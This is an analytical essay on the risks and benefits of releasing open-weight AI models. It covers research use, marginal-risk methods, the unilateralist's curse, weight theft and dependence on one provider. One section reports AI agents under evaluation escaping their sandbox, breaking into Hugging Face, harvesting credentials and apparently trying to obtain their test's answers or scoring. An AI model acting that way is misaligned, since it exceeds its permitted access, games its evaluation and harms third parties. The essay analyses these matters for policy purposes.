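In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles from all fields for language models that researchers had used, not just mentioned. In the first half of 2026, an open-weight model family was used in 44.0 percent of papers that used only one family and 87.2 percent of papers that used several. Overall, 32,388 of 45,125 papers (72 percent) used an open-weight model. Dong and colleagues found a lower share in language processing, where 53.6 percent of papers since 2023 used an open-weight model.

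Neither count isolates safety or security research or shows that the researchers needed the weights. Dunivin found that the recent growth came from Chinese models, especially Alibaba's Qwen, while use of Mistral and Meta's Llama declined. After adjusting for differences such as field and date, Dunivin estimated that 37.1 percent of single-family papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2 percent of papers with no visible link to China. Price, language and availability probably explain much of this difference. More than half of single-family papers still used no open-weight model, so a paid service is evidently good enough for many researchers.

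The models that researchers download are also much smaller than the models people argue about. In the papers Dong and colleagues examined, the median open-weight model had 8 billion weights, about one percent as many as GLM-5.3. Use of models above 70 billion weights was concentrated in relatively few institutions. This is a problem for the argument as a whole, because running costs high enough to keep out attackers would also keep out many researchers. If $10,000 a day is too much for an unskilled attacker, it is also too much for most university groups, and any saving from cheap rental or a compressed copy is available to both.

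The evidence that open weights help research is strong, but most of it comes from models that few people consider dangerous. It supports a steady supply of small and medium-sized open models more clearly than the release of each new leading one. But Lambert argues in *Lessons from the hacks* (2026) that some questions, such as how large-scale training by trial and error affects a model's behaviour, require models near the frontier, and that outsiders can study these only if they are open. Lambert's main example is a break-in that took place the month before.

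### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could find and exploit software flaws. Uren reports that OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one that OpenAI had not yet released.

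According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a system for storing and distributing software packages. They took control of a code-testing machine outside OpenAI and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. They gave the site a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in how its servers process data. One exposed passwords and other secrets, and the other let the agents run their own code. They used the credentials they collected to move into several of Hugging Face's internal systems.

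Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that most of these actions failed but that together they gave the agents access. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. METR, which evaluates AI models and later investigated the incident, thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. The agents reached only five datasets of customer content, all of which seemed to be connected with such tests, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

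The company's own AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion. To investigate, its staff first sent the logs to leading closed models through commercial services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

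The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and used it to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched, decode most of the disguised commands and separate real damage from decoys. They wrote that this took hours and would usually have taken days. Because the model ran locally, the logs, which contained working credentials, never left the company. The company advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

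Ng concluded that open models make defence easier and therefore increase safety. The incident supports the claim that they make defence easier. The account of the blocked requests comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, but it is specific and plausible. It does not follow that open models increase safety, because attackers can use them too. The agents broke in with their safeguards off, and while only OpenAI could turn off the safeguards on its own closed models, anyone can do so on a downloaded one. Uren therefore treats the incident as a preview of what hostile users will do once open-weight models become equally capable.

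It is also unclear how much of the problem was due to closed weights. A provider that had verified Hugging Face's security team in advance could have let its requests through. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. The investigation also did not require the most capable model, since GLM-5.2 was months behind the leading closed models.

### Six steps for judging what a release adds

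One incident cannot show how release changes risk overall. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a more systematic method, based on marginal risk, in which an analyst works through six steps for each kind of misuse. The table gives their own 2024 answers for two kinds.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who poses it | Hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
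| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | Photo editing and face-swapping tools; one bot had made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Several layers of protection, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can take images down |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Many real cases, often by people without technical skill |
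| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Very hard to stop the models spreading; easier to act against specialised versions |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them | Models already released will remain in use |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low for the first kind of misuse and considerable for the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, and six were incomplete. The incomplete studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk to society, though this does not make them wrong. The method also helps explain why people talk past each other. For example, one person may describe a threat, such as a model's ability to write a convincing scam email, and another may reply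 by describing an existing defence, such as spam filters.

The 2024 verdict on software flaws should not be carried over to 2026, because it depended on the absence of known cases and on an assumption that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. Both need checking again for models as skilled as GLM-5.3. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not show how to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding a model, and that it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. The fourth step is also better suited to frequent harms, such as a wave of fake images, than to catastrophes too rare to show up in a few years of evidence.

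Bengio and colleagues raise the more basic objection that each release moves the baseline for the next, so the total risk can grow without anyone having approved it. The problem is worse when developers anticipate one another. Suppose two companies are about to publish equally capable models. If each takes the other's release for granted, each finds that its own adds almost nothing, yet together they add the full risk. A similar problem affects Lambert's argument that dangerous abilities will reach open models sooner or later, so a ban would only delay the harm. The argument may be correct about any single country or company, but it would still justify every step toward a level of risk that nobody would have chosen.

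Defenders of the method can reply that it does not require a particular baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with other situations, including hypothetical ones, so an analyst could compare each new model with the world at a fixed date or assess a group of expected releases together. The baseline can fall as well as rise, because defences also improve between releases. And a developer deciding about one model can change only what that model adds, so withholding it will not reduce a total that is already too high.

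These replies work only if somebody tracks the total risk. One way is to combine marginal risk with limits that don't change when other models appear. Tse and colleagues use red lines for outcomes they consider unacceptable and yellow lines for early warnings. Because fewer safeguards remain after an open release, they want pre-release tests to trigger precautions at a lower level of ability than for a closed model.

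### Deep access without public release

If the main benefit of open weights is research, developers could give researchers deep access to models while keeping the weights private. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) explains why ordinary access is too shallow for serious testing. Charnock and colleagues, who build on that paper, distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator see all activations and fine-tune the model.

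Evaluators could get white-box access without receiving a copy of the model, by running their tests through an interface that never reveals the weights or inside a secure computing environment. Charnock and colleagues accept that this takes staff time and creates some risk of leaks or misuse, but think safeguards borrowed from other industries can probably handle both. Some of the technology is still awkward. For example, secure environments require all parties to be online at the same time, and the tools need to become more efficient before companies can use them for very large calculations.

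In practice, outsiders get much less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluators have only black-box access. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their access was unusually close, but only three people had it, and they did not examine the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's own investigation.

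OpenAI has a separate scheme for security researchers, called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which people who verify their identity meet fewer refusals. OpenAI introduced a more permissive model in April 2026, at first only for vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, according to Axios's *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Individuals need a paid subscription and a physical security key, and may test only systems they own or have permission to test, according to OpenAI's help pages. A scheme like this might have solved Hugging Face's problem with refusals, but the logs would still have gone to another company, and verified users cannot examine or alter the model's internals.

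Both routes favour people a company already has reason to trust. The Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) asks who decides which users are legitimate, and warns that researchers outside Western institutions may lose out. It mentions GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model for the life sciences that only selected users can try. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an academic complained that ordinary biomedical questions met blanket refusals and that scientists in Brazil and elsewhere struggled to get access. That is one person's experience, but a doctoral student with no contacts at a leading company would probably face similar obstacles.

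Researchers who test a model without permission also risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies promise not to punish good-faith testing. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter demanding the same, according to Sumability's *AI Researchers Call for Safe Harbor to Allow Independent Safety Testing*. Such a promise would protect people who study a model's answers but would not let them study its activations or keep a copy for later replication.

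Deep access could therefore replace public release when the aim is to audit one model. It is poorly suited to the thousands of studies that people carry out on downloaded models without asking permission, because a company cannot supervise that many outsiders in its offices. But most of those studies use models far smaller than the ones whose release is in dispute. Withholding the strongest weights would do the most damage to research on near-frontier models by people whom no company has invited.

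## The case that open weights make rare catastrophes more likely

Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot take them back, see who is using them or stop anyone from altering them. The worst outcome then depends on the most dangerous person who obtains a copy, even if almost everyone else uses the model well. Someone can therefore agree that open weights are very useful to researchers and still think the most capable models are too dangerous to publish.

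### What a developer gives up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber skills of two open-weight models in 2026. AISI writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that an open-weight release permanently ends the developer's ability to detect misuse, restrict access or withdraw the model, so releasing a model with dangerous capabilities this way creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI does not oppose open weights, and some of its own safety research depends on them.

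The fact that a release of weights can't be undone is a problem mainly because developers misjudge their models. In August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, Brockman admitted in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks, and wrote that it was tightening its safety requirements. It could do so because it still controlled the models. If it had published the weights, it would have discovered its mistake too late to restrict them.

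A model can stop being dangerous while its weights are still available, though. Anyone can still download GPT-2, but people no longer worry about it. The risk lasts only until defences catch up with what the model can do, which may take weeks for a software flaw and much longer for a new disease.

Losing monitoring matters even when monitoring would not have stopped an attack. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, points out that hackers who use a closed model leave a record with its provider. They can open fake accounts and get the model to help, but if anyone discovers them later, their methods, goals and targets are in the logs. Saxe thinks this risk had helped keep attackers from making full use of AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 removed it because they could run the model privately.

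This is plausible, but Saxe gives no figures for how many attackers the logs deter. Fear of exposure also works best on criminals who want to avoid prison, and would do little to deter someone prepared to die in an attack, although a provider that noticed the preparations could still alert the police. Saxe still wants developers to give defenders their best models as soon as possible, even if attackers sometimes gain access to the hosted versions too.

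An open-weight model's risk is harder to assess before release because other people can alter the model. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer has to consider the whole range of versions other people might make. Users can fine-tune a model, edit its weights, merge it with another model or train a new one on its answers, and current safeguards typically fail in some of the resulting versions. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper reported finding about 7,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for two words that people use to advertise the removal of safeguards. Most people who download these models probably just want a chatbot that doesn't lecture them, but people who intend harm can download them too.

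Altering a model can also add abilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the altered versions of gpt-oss OpenAI tested improved most in biology, though on average they still performed below OpenAI's closed model o3. An open model can also make closed ones easier to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed models, which would be harder to find in the closed models directly.

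### The most dangerous user

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that in any large population a few people will be willing to do almost any terrible thing, out of hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so would greatly harm them. Very few people are able to kill on a vast scale, so hardly anyone is both willing and able, and this has protected everyone else.

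This protection could fail if many more people become able to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a million is willing to cause one, regardless of ability. If 1,000 people are able to do it, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about 0.1 percent. With 100,000 able people it is about 10 percent, and with a million it is 63 percent. The typical person is equally harmless in all three cases. The real risk may grow faster than this, because people who spend ten years training as virologists have colleagues and careers to lose, and someone who gets the same ability from a model may not.

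Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless governments become far better at preventing crime and cooperating with each other. He regards this as an open question but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The case against releasing a particular model depends only on the much weaker claim that some people would use the model to cause mass death and that release would enable more of them to do so.

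### When one developer is enough

The decision to release has a similar weakness, because a single developer can make it for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, who introduced a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but apparently had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

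When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, the one who is most optimistic about it decides whether it happens. If the step is in fact harmful, and each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten developers each independently have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. This is true even if every developer is careful and wants what is best for everyone.

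The formula assumes that the developers' errors are independent, but developers read the same research and use some of the same tests. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 10 percent. If they formed two groups of five and the members of each group always agreed, it would be 19 percent. The true figure for ten equally careful developers is probably between 10 and 65 percent.

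But developers are not equally careful. If nine of them had a 1 percent chance of error and the tenth had a 50 percent chance, the chance of at least one release would be 54 percent, and nearly all of that would be due to the tenth. Commercial pressure would raise the chance further. The formula also assumes that all ten developers have a model capable of doing the damage, which is rarely true if only the very best models are capable of it.

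Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each developer should allow for being the most optimistic one. In their example, someone deciding alone should act on any positive estimate of the benefit, but if four people can act, each should do so only if the estimated benefit exceeds the typical error in such estimates. Another remedy is a majority vote. At least six of the ten independent developers above would then have to be wrong, which would happen about once in 7,000 such decisions.

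Scientists have sometimes managed this kind of restraint. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines. AI companies compete much more directly than those scientists did, and they work under different governments. Bostrom and colleagues admit that national laws may only shift the problem to countries, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest.

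Critics reply that many of history's best decisions were unilateral (see *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*). Bostrom et al. discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias toward acting alone did some good. Neither answer shows that unilateral action is harmful on balance. But the unilateralist's curse is worse when an action can't be undone, and publishing a model's weights can't be.

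### What waiting is worth

When a step is irreversible, a developer may do better to wait even if release looks worthwhile on average. As an invented example, suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous and its release causes a loss of 15.

| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Result if dangerous (10%) | Average |
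|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2 | −13 | 0.5 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, release only if safe | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, release anyway | 1 | −14 | −0.5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing now is better than never releasing, but waiting is best if the developer learns the truth in the meantime, because it gives up one period's benefit and avoids the loss. Waiting without learning is the worst choice in the table, since the developer loses a period of benefit and the danger is unchanged.

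The tests do not have to be perfect. If they never raise a false alarm and catch a fraction d of dangerous models, waiting is worth 1.4d − 0.5, which exceeds 0.5 when d is above about 71 percent. The developer must also be willing to act on bad results. If Z.ai would have published GLM-5.3 whatever its two weeks of tests found, the delay protected the public no more than the option in the third row of the table.

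Waiting is valuable here only because the developer cannot undo the release. If it could withdraw a dangerous model after one period, and this reduced the total loss from 15 to 5, releasing immediately would be worth 1.4, more than waiting. This is one reason it can make sense to offer a model through a hosted service, but not to publish its weights, before anyone is sure it is safe.

The same reasoning can favour acting quickly when the effects of inaction are irreversible. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) applies it to climate policy, where carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Governments may gain by waiting if they learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but should cut emissions early if they learn slowly and dangerous thresholds are close. A developer who thinks defenders urgently need a model could likewise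 argue that delaying its release does permanent harm.

### If another developer will release anyway

The most common objection is that holding back one model achieves nothing because somebody else will soon publish an equally capable one. OpenAI used a version of this argument in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), reasoning that the release was unlikely to advance the biological abilities of open models much because on most tests another open-weight model already scored about as well.

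Events in 2026 gave the objection more force. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills. Less than five months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues found that it could also build complete exploits on its own. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities out of the wrong hands.

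But withholding a dangerous model can still prevent a release, even if another developer will probably release one. In the example of ten developers, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one of the other nine releases theirs, so withholding prevents a release 39 percent of the time. The objection is also weakest for the developer with the best model, because no other developer has an equivalent.

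A more precise way to judge the objection is to ask whom restraint would delay. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, does this with a mathematical model. Each group of users finds a substitute for the withheld model at some rate λ a year, through theft, a rival's release or their own work. After t years, the chance that they still have none is e^(−λt). If the model would give them a capability worth q, then releasing it adds

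q × e^(−λt)

to what they could be expected to have at that date.

Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. The attackers would take about 13 months on average and the defenders about 17, so withholding the model would delay the defenders more. After one year, release would add 39 percent of the model's full value to the attackers' expected capability and 50 percent to the defenders'. But opportunistic attackers, who would not look for a substitute, gain almost the full value from a release. The objection is therefore strong for states and wealthy criminal groups, but weak for everyone who uses only what is easy to get.

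The comparison between attackers and defenders reverses if the rates are different. If attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release would add almost four times as much for attackers as for defenders after one year. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and keeping the model closed was best in 18 percent of them. That share was 2.5 percent in the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38 percent in the quarter with the most. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate how the model works, so these shares are not probabilities. Analysts also have to supply their own estimate of the harm from an irreversible catastrophe, though they can use the model to test when that harm would change the decision.

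### The cost of running large models

A second objection is Lambert's point that large models are expensive to run. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The cost of that hardware would exclude nearly all novices and many small groups.

However, the argument about catastrophes does not depend on what most attackers can afford. Bostrom points out that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and well-funded groups like these could pay for computing. Some capable models also need much less computing. Saxe estimates that eight Nvidia H200 processors are enough for GLM-5.2, and expects criminals to set up illegal services that rent out access to such models, as they already do with stolen passwords and malicious software. Police could infiltrate or shut down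 such a service, so some monitoring might return, but only after a crime had drawn their attention.

The high cost of running a model is also only a temporary barrier to misuse, because processors become cheaper and people find ways to compress models while the published weights remain available. A developer who relies on this barrier therefore has to predict how quickly running costs will fall.

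### Published science and tiny probabilities

Scientists often publish dangerous knowledge, and an argument that implied all such publication was wrong would be too broad. In the late 1970s, the magazine *The Progressive* worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments had known until then. Bostrom and colleagues think it may still be too early to say whether the publication did harm, though anyone who learned the mechanism from it would still need the material to build a bomb.

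The argument against release covers only the part of science where publication would let many more people do severe damage and defenders could not respond in time. Biologists already treat such cases differently. After two studies that some people thought could help develop biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for misuse risk. A capable model may also be more dangerous than a paper with the same information, because it can answer follow-up questions and help a reader who gets stuck. Still, the boundary is vague, and a cautious regulator could easily draw it too widely. Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology because he considers it unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself.

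The objection about tiny probabilities is harder to answer. In the example of waiting, releasing now is best if the chance of danger is below 1 in 14, even though waiting would reveal whether the danger is real. But if the possible loss is 15 million instead of 15, a chance of about 1 in 15 million is enough to justify waiting. Anyone could therefore oppose any release by imagining a large enough disaster. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that speculative risks could become an excuse for keeping the best models behind paywalls, which would create "digital feudalism".

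Part of the answer is that someone could use the same reasoning to insist on releasing everything, by imagining a tiny chance that a withheld model would have helped to stop a pandemic. Imagined disasters on both sides give no reason to favor either policy unless there is evidence about how likely each one is. Bostrom seems to accept this. A reader's comment on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of the vulnerable world hypothesis, quotes him as saying that the case for strong countermeasures is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

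Some of the probabilities in this debate are also not tiny, as the expert forecasts of human-caused epidemics described earlier show. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* observes that leading developers and government institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI as a credible concern. But these judgements are about AI in general. Opponents of a particular release still have to show how much danger it would add, and for most models nobody has a good estimate.

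### Biological and cyber risk

The argument is much stronger for biology than for computer security, because biological harm can be greater and is harder to reverse. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who work for a year on a weapon. If they make a single small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape destruction even if several such groups existed. But if the same effort produces a pathogen that spreads on its own and kills billions after one release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

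Most cyberattacks are more like the bomb, because an intruder usually has to attack each organisation separately and victims can often restore their systems from backups. Defenders can also use the attacker's tool to repair the flaw. Brockman asked a publicly available OpenAI model to check his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. Large companies are much slower to make such repairs. Nobody can repair a human immune system this way, so people have to develop, manufacture and deliver a vaccine while the disease spreads.

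This difference also affects how to read Brockman's warning about GLM-5.3. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* reports that his post linked to the model but did not name it. He also thought defenders who acted quickly could make the internet safer than ever, so his warning, taken at face value, predicted a dangerous transition in computer security rather than a permanent loss of safety. However, he was recommending OpenAI's own security products, and both the alarm and the optimism suited the company.

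A cyberattack could be catastrophic if it spreads automatically or disables a supplier that many hospitals or power companies depend on. A released model can help more directly with a cyberattack than with a biological attack, because every step of a cyberattack may take place on a computer, while a biological attacker needs a laboratory. Open weights are therefore more likely to cause additional cyberattacks than a biological attack, but one successful biological attack could do far more damage than thousands of computer break-ins.

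Developers can also do more to make a model safe in biology before they release it, mainly by filtering information about biological threats out of the training data. *The Open-Weight Problem* (Kim, 2026) describes filtered models with 6.9 billion weights that did little better than guessing on tests of dangerous knowledge. They still scored well below unfiltered models after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the training computation. It did not stop the models from using dangerous documents that a user gave them, and nobody knows how well it would work on a model a hundred times larger. Hacking skill is harder to remove because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

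Evidence about cyber risk will also arrive sooner than evidence about engineered pandemics. Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that events can disprove the prediction that open models would cripple computer systems. Lambert had seen little public sign of such damage a month after the release of GLM-5.3, but became more nervous when developers disclosed a wave of serious software flaws in October. Özcan and colleagues caution that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. This is nearly right for an engineered pandemic, because a doubled chance of catastrophe could go unnoticed, as in the invented example, but it is too strong for cyber risk, where a large increase in attacks should become visible within months.

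## The case that closed development has catastrophic risks of its own

Critics of closed development think that keeping weights private shifts the risk of catastrophe without removing it. The argument against publishing powerful models assumes that a closed model stays with its developer and that the developer and its government will use it well, and critics doubt both assumptions. Someone may steal the model, too many organisations may come to depend on one provider, or the people in control may do the harm themselves.

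### Theft

If someone steals a closed model, only the thief gains access, whereas publishing the model would give it to attackers and defenders at the same time. After a theft, most defenders have no copy to test their own systems with, and they may not know about the theft.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, defines the five security levels usually used to judge how hard such a theft would be. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. In early December 2026, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

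*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, notes that Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown flaws. Anthropic thinks no leading developer can stop these attackers yet.

One of the company's protections against theft is a limit on how fast data can leave its machines. At one megabyte per second, copying a model that fills 1.5 terabytes, as GLM-5.3 does in a common format, would take about 17 days, which gives the company time to notice. If the thief first compressed the model to 217 gigabytes, copying it would take only two and a half days.

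Spies are clearly interested in these companies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and reports that Anthropic expects more job applicants with false identities. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

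The best-documented incidents of 2026 involved unauthorized use of closed models, not theft of their weights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) describes a private online group that began using Mythos Preview in April, on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group reportedly did not use it for hacking. Anthropic later said that, in what seems to be the same incident, contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them send requests to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic cut off this access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody took any weights. If someone had stolen the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip,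 after the contractors had had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them (distillation). In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that making distillation harder makes stealing the weights more attractive. A spy could also steal training methods, which RAND considers harder to protect than weights because the knowledge is spread among many people and systems.

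No theft of a leading model's weights has been confirmed, but this is weak evidence of safety, since a government that had stolen them would have strong reason to keep quiet. Still, the risk of theft does not necessarily make closed development as dangerous as release. In the earlier invented example, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 with the model closed and 2 in 10,000 after release. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that someone steals the closed model. If a stolen model is as dangerous as a published one, the average chance of catastrophe rises only to 1.2 in 10,000. It reaches 2 in 10,000 only if a theft raises the chance to 6 in 10,000, three times the figure for release.

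A stolen model could be much more dangerous than a published one if defenders lacked access to it, although far fewer attackers would have it unless the thief sold or published it. This is probably not the case in biology, because giving everyone the model would not produce a vaccine in time. It is more plausible in software, where a state could attack networks that nobody had checked with a comparable model. The developer can reduce this danger by sharing the model with selected defenders, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. The project eventually gave about 200 organisations access to Mythos, as Sivesind reports in *Alert* (2026). By late May they had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws.

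Defenders of closed development reply that a company can improve its security but cannot take back weights it has released. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the highest level on RAND's security scale.

This reply depends on companies actually making the improvements. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that they would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can access. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that such measures could slow the development of new models. Companies racing each other therefore have a reason to delay them, even though a stolen model, like a published one, cannot be recalled.

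### Dependence on one provider

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, which used the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but had extra filters for risky requests. On 12 June, Amazon told senior White House officials about a way around those filters, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). That afternoon, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not easily separate these users from everyone else, so it switched both models off for all customers.

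The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026), so outsiders cannot fully judge the reasons for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. David Sacks, a White House adviser, blamed Anthropic for declining to fix the problem on the government's terms.

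On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted US organisations, including infrastructure operators and federal agencies. Both models were generally back in service on 1 July, although Mythos 5 was still invitation-only.

There is little evidence about how much this hurt defenders. Sivesind writes that some companies had built Mythos into their routine work and lost it with practically no warning. Anthropic's other models kept working, however. Security vendors complained that the order had taken tools away from American defenders but not from attackers, who could still use open-weight models. But these vendors have products to sell, and Sivesind does not identify any break-in that Mythos or Fable would have prevented.

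Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, and no American official could switch off the copies that people downloaded. The security company Semgrep tested it on one common type of flaw, in which a website shows a user another user's data. GLM-5.2 scored about 39 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, compared with 32 to 37 percent for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. This suggests that GLM-5.2 was a useful backup, but Semgrep did not include Mythos in the comparison, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could replace it.

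Losing a model for two weeks is an inconvenience in a quiet month but could be disastrous during a major attack. If the attack were equally likely to start on any day of the year, it would have about a 4 percent chance of starting during a given two-week outage. But an attacker can choose when to strike, and everyone knew that Anthropic's models were off. The danger would also grow as more hospitals, banks and power companies came to rely on the same model for their defence, because they would be more likely to suffer losses at the same time.

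An outage is also easier to notice than a shared flaw. If a closed model consistently overlooks some type of software error, all the companies that use it to check their programs may leave that type of error in place.

Using several closed providers can protect a company against a technical failure at one of them, but it helps less against a government that has authority over all of them. In the same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. A downloaded model avoids this problem, and it can also help when closed services refuse a legitimate request, as Hugging Face found in July.

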